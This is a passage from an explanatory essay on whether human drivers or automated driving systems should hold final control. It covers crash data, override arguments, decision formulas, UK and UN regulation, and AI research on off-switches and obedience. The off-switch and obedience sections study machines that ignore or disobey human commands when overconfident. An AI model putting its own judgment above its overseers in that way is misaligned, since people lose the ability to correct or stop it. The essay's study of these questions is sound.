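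The average reduction and the failure may also involve different roads and different people. Waymo's benchmark leaves out freeways, so its 82% reduction does not cover the closed freeway lanes that its cars entered in 2026. Most of the people spared an injury are in other cars at intersections or on foot in the city. A car that drives past the cones endangers the crew behind them, who gain little from safer intersections elsewhere while they are at work.

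## The arguments for human override and for system authority

Crash figures compare human and automated driving overall, so they don't settle who should have control in the few seconds when the car is doing something the driver doesn't want. Someone can accept that Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same streets and still want a brake pedal in case one of the cars heads for traffic cones.

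*Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) summarizes the traditional view, which comes from aircraft cockpits, as "the human must have final authority over the automation", and argues that this principle holds only in some circumstances.

### The case for letting the driver override

The argument for override has five steps:

1. Self-driving systems fail in some unfamiliar situations.
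2. People understand some of those situations better than the system does.
3. An attentive driver can tell when the system is getting one wrong.
4. The driver can act in time.
5. Whoever answers for the driving should be able to control it.

Few people dispute that self-driving systems fail in unfamiliar situations, as Waymo's cars recently did in construction zones. The main objection to human override is that these failures are temporary, so a fault that justifies overriding the system this year may be gone by next year. But engineers mostly fix problems they have already seen, so as a system improves, a larger share of its remaining failures comes from situations that nobody prepared it for.

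The driver at the closed ramp knows what a waving worker wants, but the software may fail to interpret the gesture. People also get rare situations wrong, as when five human drivers passed the stopped school bus in Austin. No published study seems to have tested people and current systems on the same rare hazards, so the size of the human advantage is unknown. A defender of override can reply that drivers need to outperform the system only in the situations where they intervene, such as closed ramps.

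That reply works only if drivers can tell when to step in, which is the weakest part of the argument. A driver sees what the car does but not why. If it brakes on an apparently empty road, it may have misclassified steam as a wall, or its radar may have detected a stopped car that the driver can't see yet. The braking feels the same in both cases. A screen showing the car's planned path would help, since a line drawn through a row of cones is easy to judge. It would be less help to drivers like the 28% on Volvo's test track who watched an obstacle until they hit it.

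In *When human beings are like drunk robots*, the philosophers Sparrow and Howard (2017) expect an ordinary person supervising a car that is 99.9% reliable to stop paying attention quickly. Monitoring the driver could prevent this, but they think it would remove the point of buying the car, and they predicted that customers would turn against systems that still needed watching. Research on vigilance mostly supports their view of attention, but their prediction about customers has been wrong so far. Supervised systems have spread widely, while European carmakers have struggled to sell systems that let the driver look away.

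Sparrow and Howard also doubt that people can act in time. When a child runs out from behind a parked car, there is only a fraction of a second to react, but a person who has stopped following the road needs at least two seconds, and perhaps more than 30, to understand what is going on. The takeover experiments support this for drivers on call. But many rare hazards, such as the closed ramp or the stopped Honda in San Antonio, leave enough time for a supervising driver who is watching the road to act.

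The principle that responsibility and control belong together is a moral claim, and someone could hold it even if overrides saved nobody. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014) argue that users can legitimately be blamed for failing to intervene only if they had a real chance to do so. However, a legislator can satisfy the principle either by giving drivers more control or by relieving them of blame. Robotaxi passengers already fit the principle, since they have no control and bear no blame. But their own safety is still at stake, and a passenger whose car is driving into floodwater has a reason to want some way to stop it, whoever pays for the damage. That reason supports giving passengers a stop button more clearly than it supports giving them a steering wheel.

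The factual steps also have to hold together on the same occasion. Suppose the driver is attentive 80% of the time, recognises 80% of the system's errors when attentive, and responds correctly and in time to 80% of those. The share of errors that the driver corrects is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

A driver whose three rates are all fairly good still catches only half of the system's mistakes. Human override is still worth having at that level, as long as the driver doesn't do more harm by intervening when the system is right.

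### The case for letting the system prevail

People who favour system authority point out that software reacts faster than a person, never gets bored and makes fewer mistakes overall. They add that pedestrians and other road users never agreed to bear the risk of a driver's errors.

At 100 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 42 metres before braking, while a system that needs 0.3 seconds travels about 8. This advantage depends on recognising the hazard. In Tempe, Uber's software detected a woman crossing the road 5.6 seconds before impact but made almost no use of that time. But recognition is fairly easy in the most common emergencies, such as a car ahead braking hard, and automatic braking roughly halved such crashes in one study of freeway driving. The system's faster reactions are therefore a good reason to give it authority in ordinary emergencies, but only a weak reason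 when the hazard is unusual.

Nautilus' *Your Robot Car Should Ignore You*, by the engineer Hod Lipson and the technology writer Melba Kurman, argues on grounds of attention that humans and robots should not take turns at the wheel. It compares the arrangement to what naval officers call split responsibility, in which two people share a vital task and each may assume that the other will deal with a problem.

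Their evidence includes a track study at Virginia Tech in which 12 people drove for about three hours with various driver-assistance features. With lane centring on, 58% watched part of a DVD and 25% read. Overall, they looked away from the road about a third of the time. The researchers encouraged distraction by supplying reading material and films and seating a colleague with a laptop beside each driver, though some participants still resisted.

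Even if most drivers stop watching the road, that doesn't justify designing a car to ignore those who still do. Engineers can design a car that never relies on its driver but still obeys a driver who brakes. The danger is that a company may leave gaps in the system because a human is there to cover them, as Uber did when it relied on the operator during a one-second pause in braking. That is a reason to test the system as though nobody were there, but it doesn't require taking away the driver's ability to brake.

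Waymo's crash record is the best evidence that software can make fewer errors than people. But a system that drives better than a person on 999 occasions out of 1,000 may drive worse on the one occasion when the driver grabs the wheel, because the grab is some evidence that something unusual is happening. That evidence is weaker the more often drivers grab the wheel for no good reason.

### Sparrow and Howard against manual driving

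Sparrow and Howard extend the argument about risk to third parties into a case against all manual driving. They say people may have a right to risk their own lives but have a much weaker right to endanger others who haven't consented. The public tolerates the dangers of driving because it needs transport, and resents dangers beyond that need, as support for drink-driving laws shows. Once a driverless car can make the same trip at less risk to others, anyone who takes the wheel adds an unnecessary danger. They argue that such a driver would be the moral equivalent of a drunk robot, and that manual driving should then be illegal. By the same reasoning, selling driverless cars is unethical while they are more dangerous than human drivers.

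Sparrow and Howard expect the courts to apply pressure before parliaments do. An injured pedestrian could sue a driver for choosing manual mode, or sue a manufacturer for fitting a steering wheel. Since people keep their cars for about a decade, they think a ban would probably begin with new cars that have no manual option, or with a rule against driving by hand in a car that can drive itself. Verdict's *Self-Driving Cars Mandatory* (2016) also supports an eventual ban. It argues that the case against regulation is strongest when people endanger only themselves, and that drivers endanger others too.

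One criticism starts from how widely people accept driving. *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* (2016) reports that philosophers generally treat driving as a clearly permissible risk, and that most would reject a theory of risk if it forbade driving. Sparrow and Howard can answer that driving was permissible because there was no safer way to get the same benefits, and that a safer way may become available.

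Dakota Digital Academy's *A duty to use autonomous vehicles* argues that a duty to buy and use a driverless car would restrict freedom and would therefore need extraordinary evidence. Showing that something is permissible, or even good, doesn't show that everyone must do it. This objection is stronger against such a duty than against a ban on manual driving, which would leave people free to walk or take a bus.

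Speed limiters are a more awkward comparison for Sparrow and Howard. Limiters would save many lives, yet the public has never demanded them. Sparrow and Howard reply that a limiter takes something away from drivers, while a driverless car offers them something. That may predict public opinion well, but it doesn't explain why the moral argument should apply to one technology and not the other. The European Union has required speed assistance in all new cars since July 2024, and drivers can override it.

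A car can also be safer than the average driver without being safer than most drivers. Suppose 10% of drivers have ten crashes per million miles and the other 90% have one. The average is

0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9

A car with 1.5 crashes per million miles is safer than the average human driver but less safe than nine drivers in ten. Making everyone use it would reduce total crashes but put careful drivers at greater risk. Sparrow and Howard acknowledge this but reply that engineers will soon close the gap, and that governments should in any case choose the policy that saves the most lives. Someone who thinks it wrong to endanger one person for another's benefit won't accept the second argument.

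All of this concerns people who drive whole journeys by hand. A driver who lets the system drive and intervenes for three seconds once a year imposes a very different risk. A legislator who wanted to forbid such interventions on Sparrow and Howard's principle would need evidence that they endanger third parties on balance, and no company has published that evidence. The principle can also favour override, because an intervention can protect third parties such as the crew working behind the cones.

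### When a conflicting input deserves trust

Probability theory can show how much a conflicting input from the driver should count. Suppose the system's command is wrong in a share e of situations. When it is wrong, the driver intervenes correctly with probability h. When it is right, the driver intervenes needlessly with probability f. Correct interventions then occur with probability eh and needless ones with probability (1 − e)f, so that

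chance the driver is right = eh / (eh + (1 − e)f)

If a system errs once in 1,000 situations, it makes 10,000 errors in ten million situations. A driver who corrects half of them (h = 0.5) makes 5,000 correct interventions. If the driver also intervenes needlessly once in 10,000 situations (f = 0.0001), that adds about 1,000 interventions. About 5,000 of the 6,000 interventions, or 83%, are therefore correct.

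Now suppose engineers improve the system until it errs once in 100,000 situations. In ten million situations it makes 100 errors. The driver corrects 50 of them but still interferes needlessly about 1,000 times, so only about 5% of the interventions are correct. The driver is as good as before, but the system has improved so much that when they disagree, the driver is usually wrong.

The advantage shifts from human override to system authority when the system's error rate falls to about f/h, which for this driver is 0.0002, or one error in 5,000 situations. For a worse driver, it shifts at a much higher error rate. The table compares the driver above with a careless one who corrects 10% of errors and intervenes needlessly once in 1,000 situations.

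| System's error rate | Attentive driver is right | Careless driver is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99.8% | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 98% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 83% | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 33% | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5% | 0.1% |

The formula must use the error rate for the current situation. A system that errs once in 100,000 situations overall might err once in ten on unfamiliar road layouts. There, an attentive driver who disagrees with the system is almost certainly right, and even a careless one usually is. The formula therefore supports system authority on familiar roads and human override on unfamiliar ones, provided the car can distinguish between them. If it misclassifies the closed ramp as an ordinary one, it will use the wrong row of the table.

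The chance that a driver's input is accidental also varies. A firm turn of the wheel by someone looking at the road is much less likely to be accidental than a nudge from someone reaching into the back seat. UN Regulation 157 already requires the steering threshold for an override to take account of whether the driver is attentive.

### Why braking and accelerating need different rules

An input can deserve obedience even if it is probably wrong, because the two possible mistakes may do very different amounts of harm. Let p be the chance that the driver is right, A the harm from ignoring a correct input, and B the harm from obeying a needless one. The car should obey when

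p × A > (1 − p) × B

which means when

p > B / (A + B)

Suppose that ignoring a correct press of the brake does 50 units of harm, while obeying a needless one does 1. The car should then obey any press that has more than about a 2% (1/51) chance of being correct. Even with the excellent system above, that chance is 5%, so the car should obey the brake pedal.

For a fully pressed accelerator, the harms are roughly reversed. Suppose that ignoring a justified press does 5 units of harm, because the car is slow to clear a junction, and that obeying a mistaken press does 50. The car should then obey only if the chance that the driver is right exceeds 91% (50/55), so it should not obey even the driver who is right 83% of the time. Pedal errors also make needless inputs more common. A car following such a rule would have resisted the Katy driver's command without having to identify the reason for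 it.

These units of harm are invented, and they change with the traffic. If a lorry is following closely, a needless hard stop might do 10 units of harm instead of 1, which raises the threshold for braking from 2% to 17%. The car could then brake less sharply instead of ignoring the driver. Steering errors have no usual ranking, because a needless swerve does little harm if the next lane is empty but may kill somebody if it is occupied.

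### What the formula leaves out

Nobody has published reliable values for h and f. To estimate them, researchers would need to simulate what would have happened without each intervention, and the values would depend on what they counted as one situation. They would also have to measure h in the moments when the system fails, which may be hard for the driver too.

The formula classifies every intervention as either correct or needless, but a driver can correctly recognize that the system is wrong and then steer into something else. It also applies only when the driver intervenes, and the San Antonio driver did not.

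The rule for who has final control also changes how people behave. Drivers who find that the car ignores their inputs may stop intervening, or may push the controls so hard that accidental and deliberate inputs become difficult to distinguish. Engineers who know that nobody can correct the system may build it more carefully. The car rarely has to either follow the driver's input completely or ignore it, since it can slow down while the driver and the system disagree.

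### Shifting authority with the time available

Toshiyuki Inagaki, an engineer at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, has long argued that authority should pass between driver and car according to the circumstances. *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour* (Inagaki, 2011) argues that a car must sometimes take authority without the driver's agreement.

The paper with Thomas Sheridan of MIT works through two cases. In one, the car ahead slows sharply and the driver fails to brake. The system can either sound a warning or apply the brakes. A warning prevents the crash with probability

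P(danger detected) × P(driver's inaction detected) × P(driver responds to the warning)

Automatic braking, unlike a warning, doesn't depend on the driver's response. If the system detects 95% of dangers and 99% of drivers' failures to brake, and drivers respond properly to 70% of warnings, a warning prevents 66% of the crashes and automatic braking prevents 94%. Warnings and automatic braking are equally likely to occur when there is no danger, but needless braking does more harm.

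Inagaki and Sheridan point out that a system can reduce its false alarms by waiting to collect more evidence. If the system can only give warnings, waiting uses up the seconds that the driver needs. If it can brake by itself, it can wait almost until the last moment at which braking would still work. Waiting can therefore lead to a better decision, but only if the system has the authority to carry it out.

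The same reasoning gives a rough rule for when authority should pass from the driver to the system. Suppose that in some unfamiliar scene the system would choose correctly 80% of the time, and a person with enough time would choose correctly 95% of the time. The person is the better choice only if the chance of responding in time is above 0.80/0.95, or 84%. In the earlier takeover example, 84% of drivers had taken over after about 4.1 seconds in the consistent group and about 5.6 seconds in the varied group. The system should request a takeover if more time than that is available, and otherwise act itself, even though it is less likely to choose correctly than a person with enough time. A real threshold would have to be longer, because the driver also needs time to brake or steer after taking over.

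In Inagaki and Sheridan's other case, the driver starts to change lanes without noticing a faster vehicle coming up from behind. The system can warn the driver, make the steering wheel stiffer (soft protection), or ignore the driver's steering (hard protection). Hard protection prevents the most crashes. But if the system is wrong about the other vehicle, hard protection blocks a safe lane change, while soft protection lets the driver complete it by pushing harder on the wheel.

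Inagaki and colleagues tested automatic braking and the blocking of lane changes in driving simulator experiments published in 2007 and 2008. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking, but they did not fully accept having a lane change blocked, even though blocking prevented more accidents than a warning did. The simulated system never made mistakes, so their reluctance can't have come from experiencing its errors. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people may welcome a machine that does what they have failed to do but resent one that stops them doing what they want. They favour soft protection because it lets the driver take authority back.

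Inagaki's *Human-Machine Collaboration in Automated Driving* extends the idea to conditional automation and driverless operation with a method for designing such transfers. Shared steering could make the transfer gradual, but *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control* (Wang, Na and colleagues, 2020) lists how to allocate authority according to each side's ability as an open question.

### When a machine should defer to an imperfect human

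Computer scientists have studied a more general version of the problem. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a robot that is considering an action but doesn't know how much its human user would value the result, U. It can go ahead, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide whether to switch it off. If the human always decides correctly, waiting is worth

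E[max(U, 0)]

because the human permits the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. This is never worse than going ahead, which is worth E[U], or switching off, which is worth 0. If the robot is unsure whether U is positive, waiting is strictly better. The robot's uncertainty is what gives it a reason to leave the off switch alone.

Suppose a car calculates a 90% chance that a ramp is open and a 10% chance that it leads into a construction site. Taking the ramp is worth 1 in the first case and −20 in the second.

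take the ramp: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−20) = −1.1

stop: 0

let a perfect judge decide: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

Real drivers make mistakes. If the driver is right with probability q, whether the ramp is open or closed, deferring is worth 0.9q − 2(1 − q), which is better than stopping only if q is above about 69%. The car gains less from deferring when it is more confident. If the chance that the ramp is open is 99.9%, the car does better to take it without asking, because taking it is worth about 0.98, while deferring to a driver who is right 95% of the time is worth about 0.95.

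Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that, in general, a machine should defer more when it is less certain and when the human is more reliable. But with rare hazards, the car's confidence may be misplaced. A car that hasn't recognised the cones closing a ramp may assign a 99.9% probability to the ramp being open, and would then calculate that it should ignore the person who can see them.

In *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017), Smitha Milli and colleagues compare two robots that receive a series of orders from a person. One carries out every order literally. The other infers what the person wants from all the orders so far, and sometimes disobeys. If the person makes mistakes, the second robot can do better because it can recognise an order that doesn't fit the person's aims. But if its model of those aims leaves out something the person cares about, it may disobey for bad reasons. Milli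 and colleagues conclude that robots might decide for themselves when to obey but should err on the side of obedience.

A driving system that has no category for a person directing traffic is much like a robot with a missing feature. The comparison is inexact because both papers mainly concern uncertainty about what the human wants, whereas a driver and a driving system usually share the goal of avoiding a crash but differ on what is on the road. The off-switch model also attaches no penalty to waiting, and a driver in an emergency gives only one command, so the system has no series of orders to learn from.

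### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that a human operator can absorb blame much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. When a complex system fails, responsibility falls on the nearest person, who may have had little real control, and this protects the reputation of the technology and its maker. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of the Air France A330 over the Atlantic.

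After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged Uber's operator but not the company, which fits the pattern. But that operator was streaming a television show, and the driver in San Antonio was looking at a touchscreen. People can deserve some of the blame even when others do too, as the jury found in the Benavides case.

An override that drivers can seldom use in practice can make the problem worse, because it lets a manufacturer say the driver could have prevented the crash. A fair test of an override is whether an ordinary attentive driver, knowing only what the car had revealed, would have had time to recognise the danger and respond.

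This test becomes harder to pass as partially automated cars do more on their own initiative. Mütze (2024), in *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes*, objects that a driver would remain responsible for a collision during a manoeuvre that the car had started without the driver's consent. In January 2026 a UN working group nevertheless endorsed rules that allow system-initiated manoeuvres, according to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group for which Mütze works. A driver who didn't choose to change lanes starts checking the mirrors later than one who did, and so has less chance to stop a bad lane change.

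### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons. Philosophers use it for control that makes it fair to hold someone responsible. In an influential 2018 account, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for such control. The first, which they call tracking, is that the system's behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons. The second is that this behaviour can be traced to at least one person who designed or uses the system, understands what it can do, and accepts moral responsibility for it.

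Neither the tracking condition nor the tracing condition requires a person to be able to steer. A driver who can reach every control fails the tracing condition if nobody has explained that the car ignores stationary vehicles when it is travelling above 65 mph, though an engineer at the company might meet the condition instead. A robotaxi with nobody on board could meet both conditions if it reliably kept out of closed lanes because people work there, and if identifiable engineers understood its limits and took responsibility for them. A car that drives between the cones into a closed lane fails the tracking condition, regardless of who is on board, because it does not respond to an obvious human reason to stay out.

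The account is useful because it separates control from the mere presence of a human, but it is hard to apply. It doesn't specify how reliably a system must respond to human reasons, and a company with thousands of engineers may have nobody who understands the whole system.

### Britain's user-in-charge

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 tries to match responsibility to control. The government will authorise self-driving features and specify whether each needs a user-in-charge, someone on board who could drive but isn't. While the feature is engaged, the user-in-charge can claim immunity from prosecution for offences arising from how the car is driven. SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* explains that primary responsibility lies with the authorised self-driving entity, which may be the manufacturer.

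The immunity ends if the car issues a takeover request and the user doesn't take control within the period allowed. Someone who takes control earlier also becomes the driver again, with a driver's legal duties. This creates an odd incentive not to intervene, since a user-in-charge who sees the worker at the closed ramp and swerves is legally responsible for the swerve but would keep the immunity by doing nothing. Few people would think about this in the three seconds they had, but a carmaker's lawyers might well advise customers not to take control.

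Nobody can claim the immunity yet, because there are no authorised vehicles. According to Slaughter and May's *Shaping the future of automated vehicles*, the Act received Royal Assent on 20 May 2024, but much of it depends on further regulations, and the government has asked for evidence on how far users-in-charge should be responsible for offences. CMS expects the authorisation scheme in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026), and Jones Day expects the Act to come fully into force from late 2027 (*Driverless Vehicles on British Roads Operating Under the Self-Driving Pilot Scheme*, 2026).

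Two parts of the Act have earlier start dates. The part on permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026*, 2026). Rules against marketing driver assistance as self-driving will follow on 7 January 2027 (Simmons & Simmons, *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*, 2026). London's first robotaxi service, which uses Wayve's technology and Uber's app, launched under private hire licences instead of the new permits, and those licences require a human driver (Popa, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, 2026).

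The Act's safety standard is that of a careful and competent human driver, which is higher than that of the average driver. This partly addresses the worry that a car could be safer than average and still be worse than most drivers. The government's consultation on ten draft principles for applying the standard ran until 9 September 2026.

### The UN's global rules for automated driving

In June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle regulations approved two sets of rules for conditional automation and driverless operation, with matching technical requirements but different legal force. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template that each country can choose to write into its own law. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), it passed on 24 June with votes from the United States, China, the European Union and others. UN Regulation No. 185 binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise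 one another's approvals.

Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News expected it to take effect in about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026) is dated 30 July and gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027.

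A manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, using a structured argument backed by simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026) explains that the rules distinguish features that need a person to take over from those that don't. For features that do, the system must check that the person is ready before handing over control, and bring the car to a safe state itself if nobody responds.

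The draft rules leave room for system authority. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), which describes them, gives disabling the manual controls while the system is active as an example of a safeguard against foreseeable misuse. A manufacturer that did this would have to defend it as part of its safety argument. It should show how often people in its test cars intervened correctly, how often they intervened needlessly, and how the car would behave in a scene it failed to recognise. Data only from scenes the car did recognise would make locked controls look safer than they are.

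The UN rules don't decide who is liable after a crash. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, argues that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving. In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act will determine liability. In *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*, Gardner (2026) expects the UN standards to inform technical approval and the Act to govern authorisation, licensing and oversight on the road.

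China published its own mandatory standard, GB 44721, on the same day as the UN notice. It will apply to new types of vehicle from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). If the driver of a Level 3 car doesn't take over, the car must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, and it must be able to change lanes to do so. This could get it out of the path of traffic before it stops.
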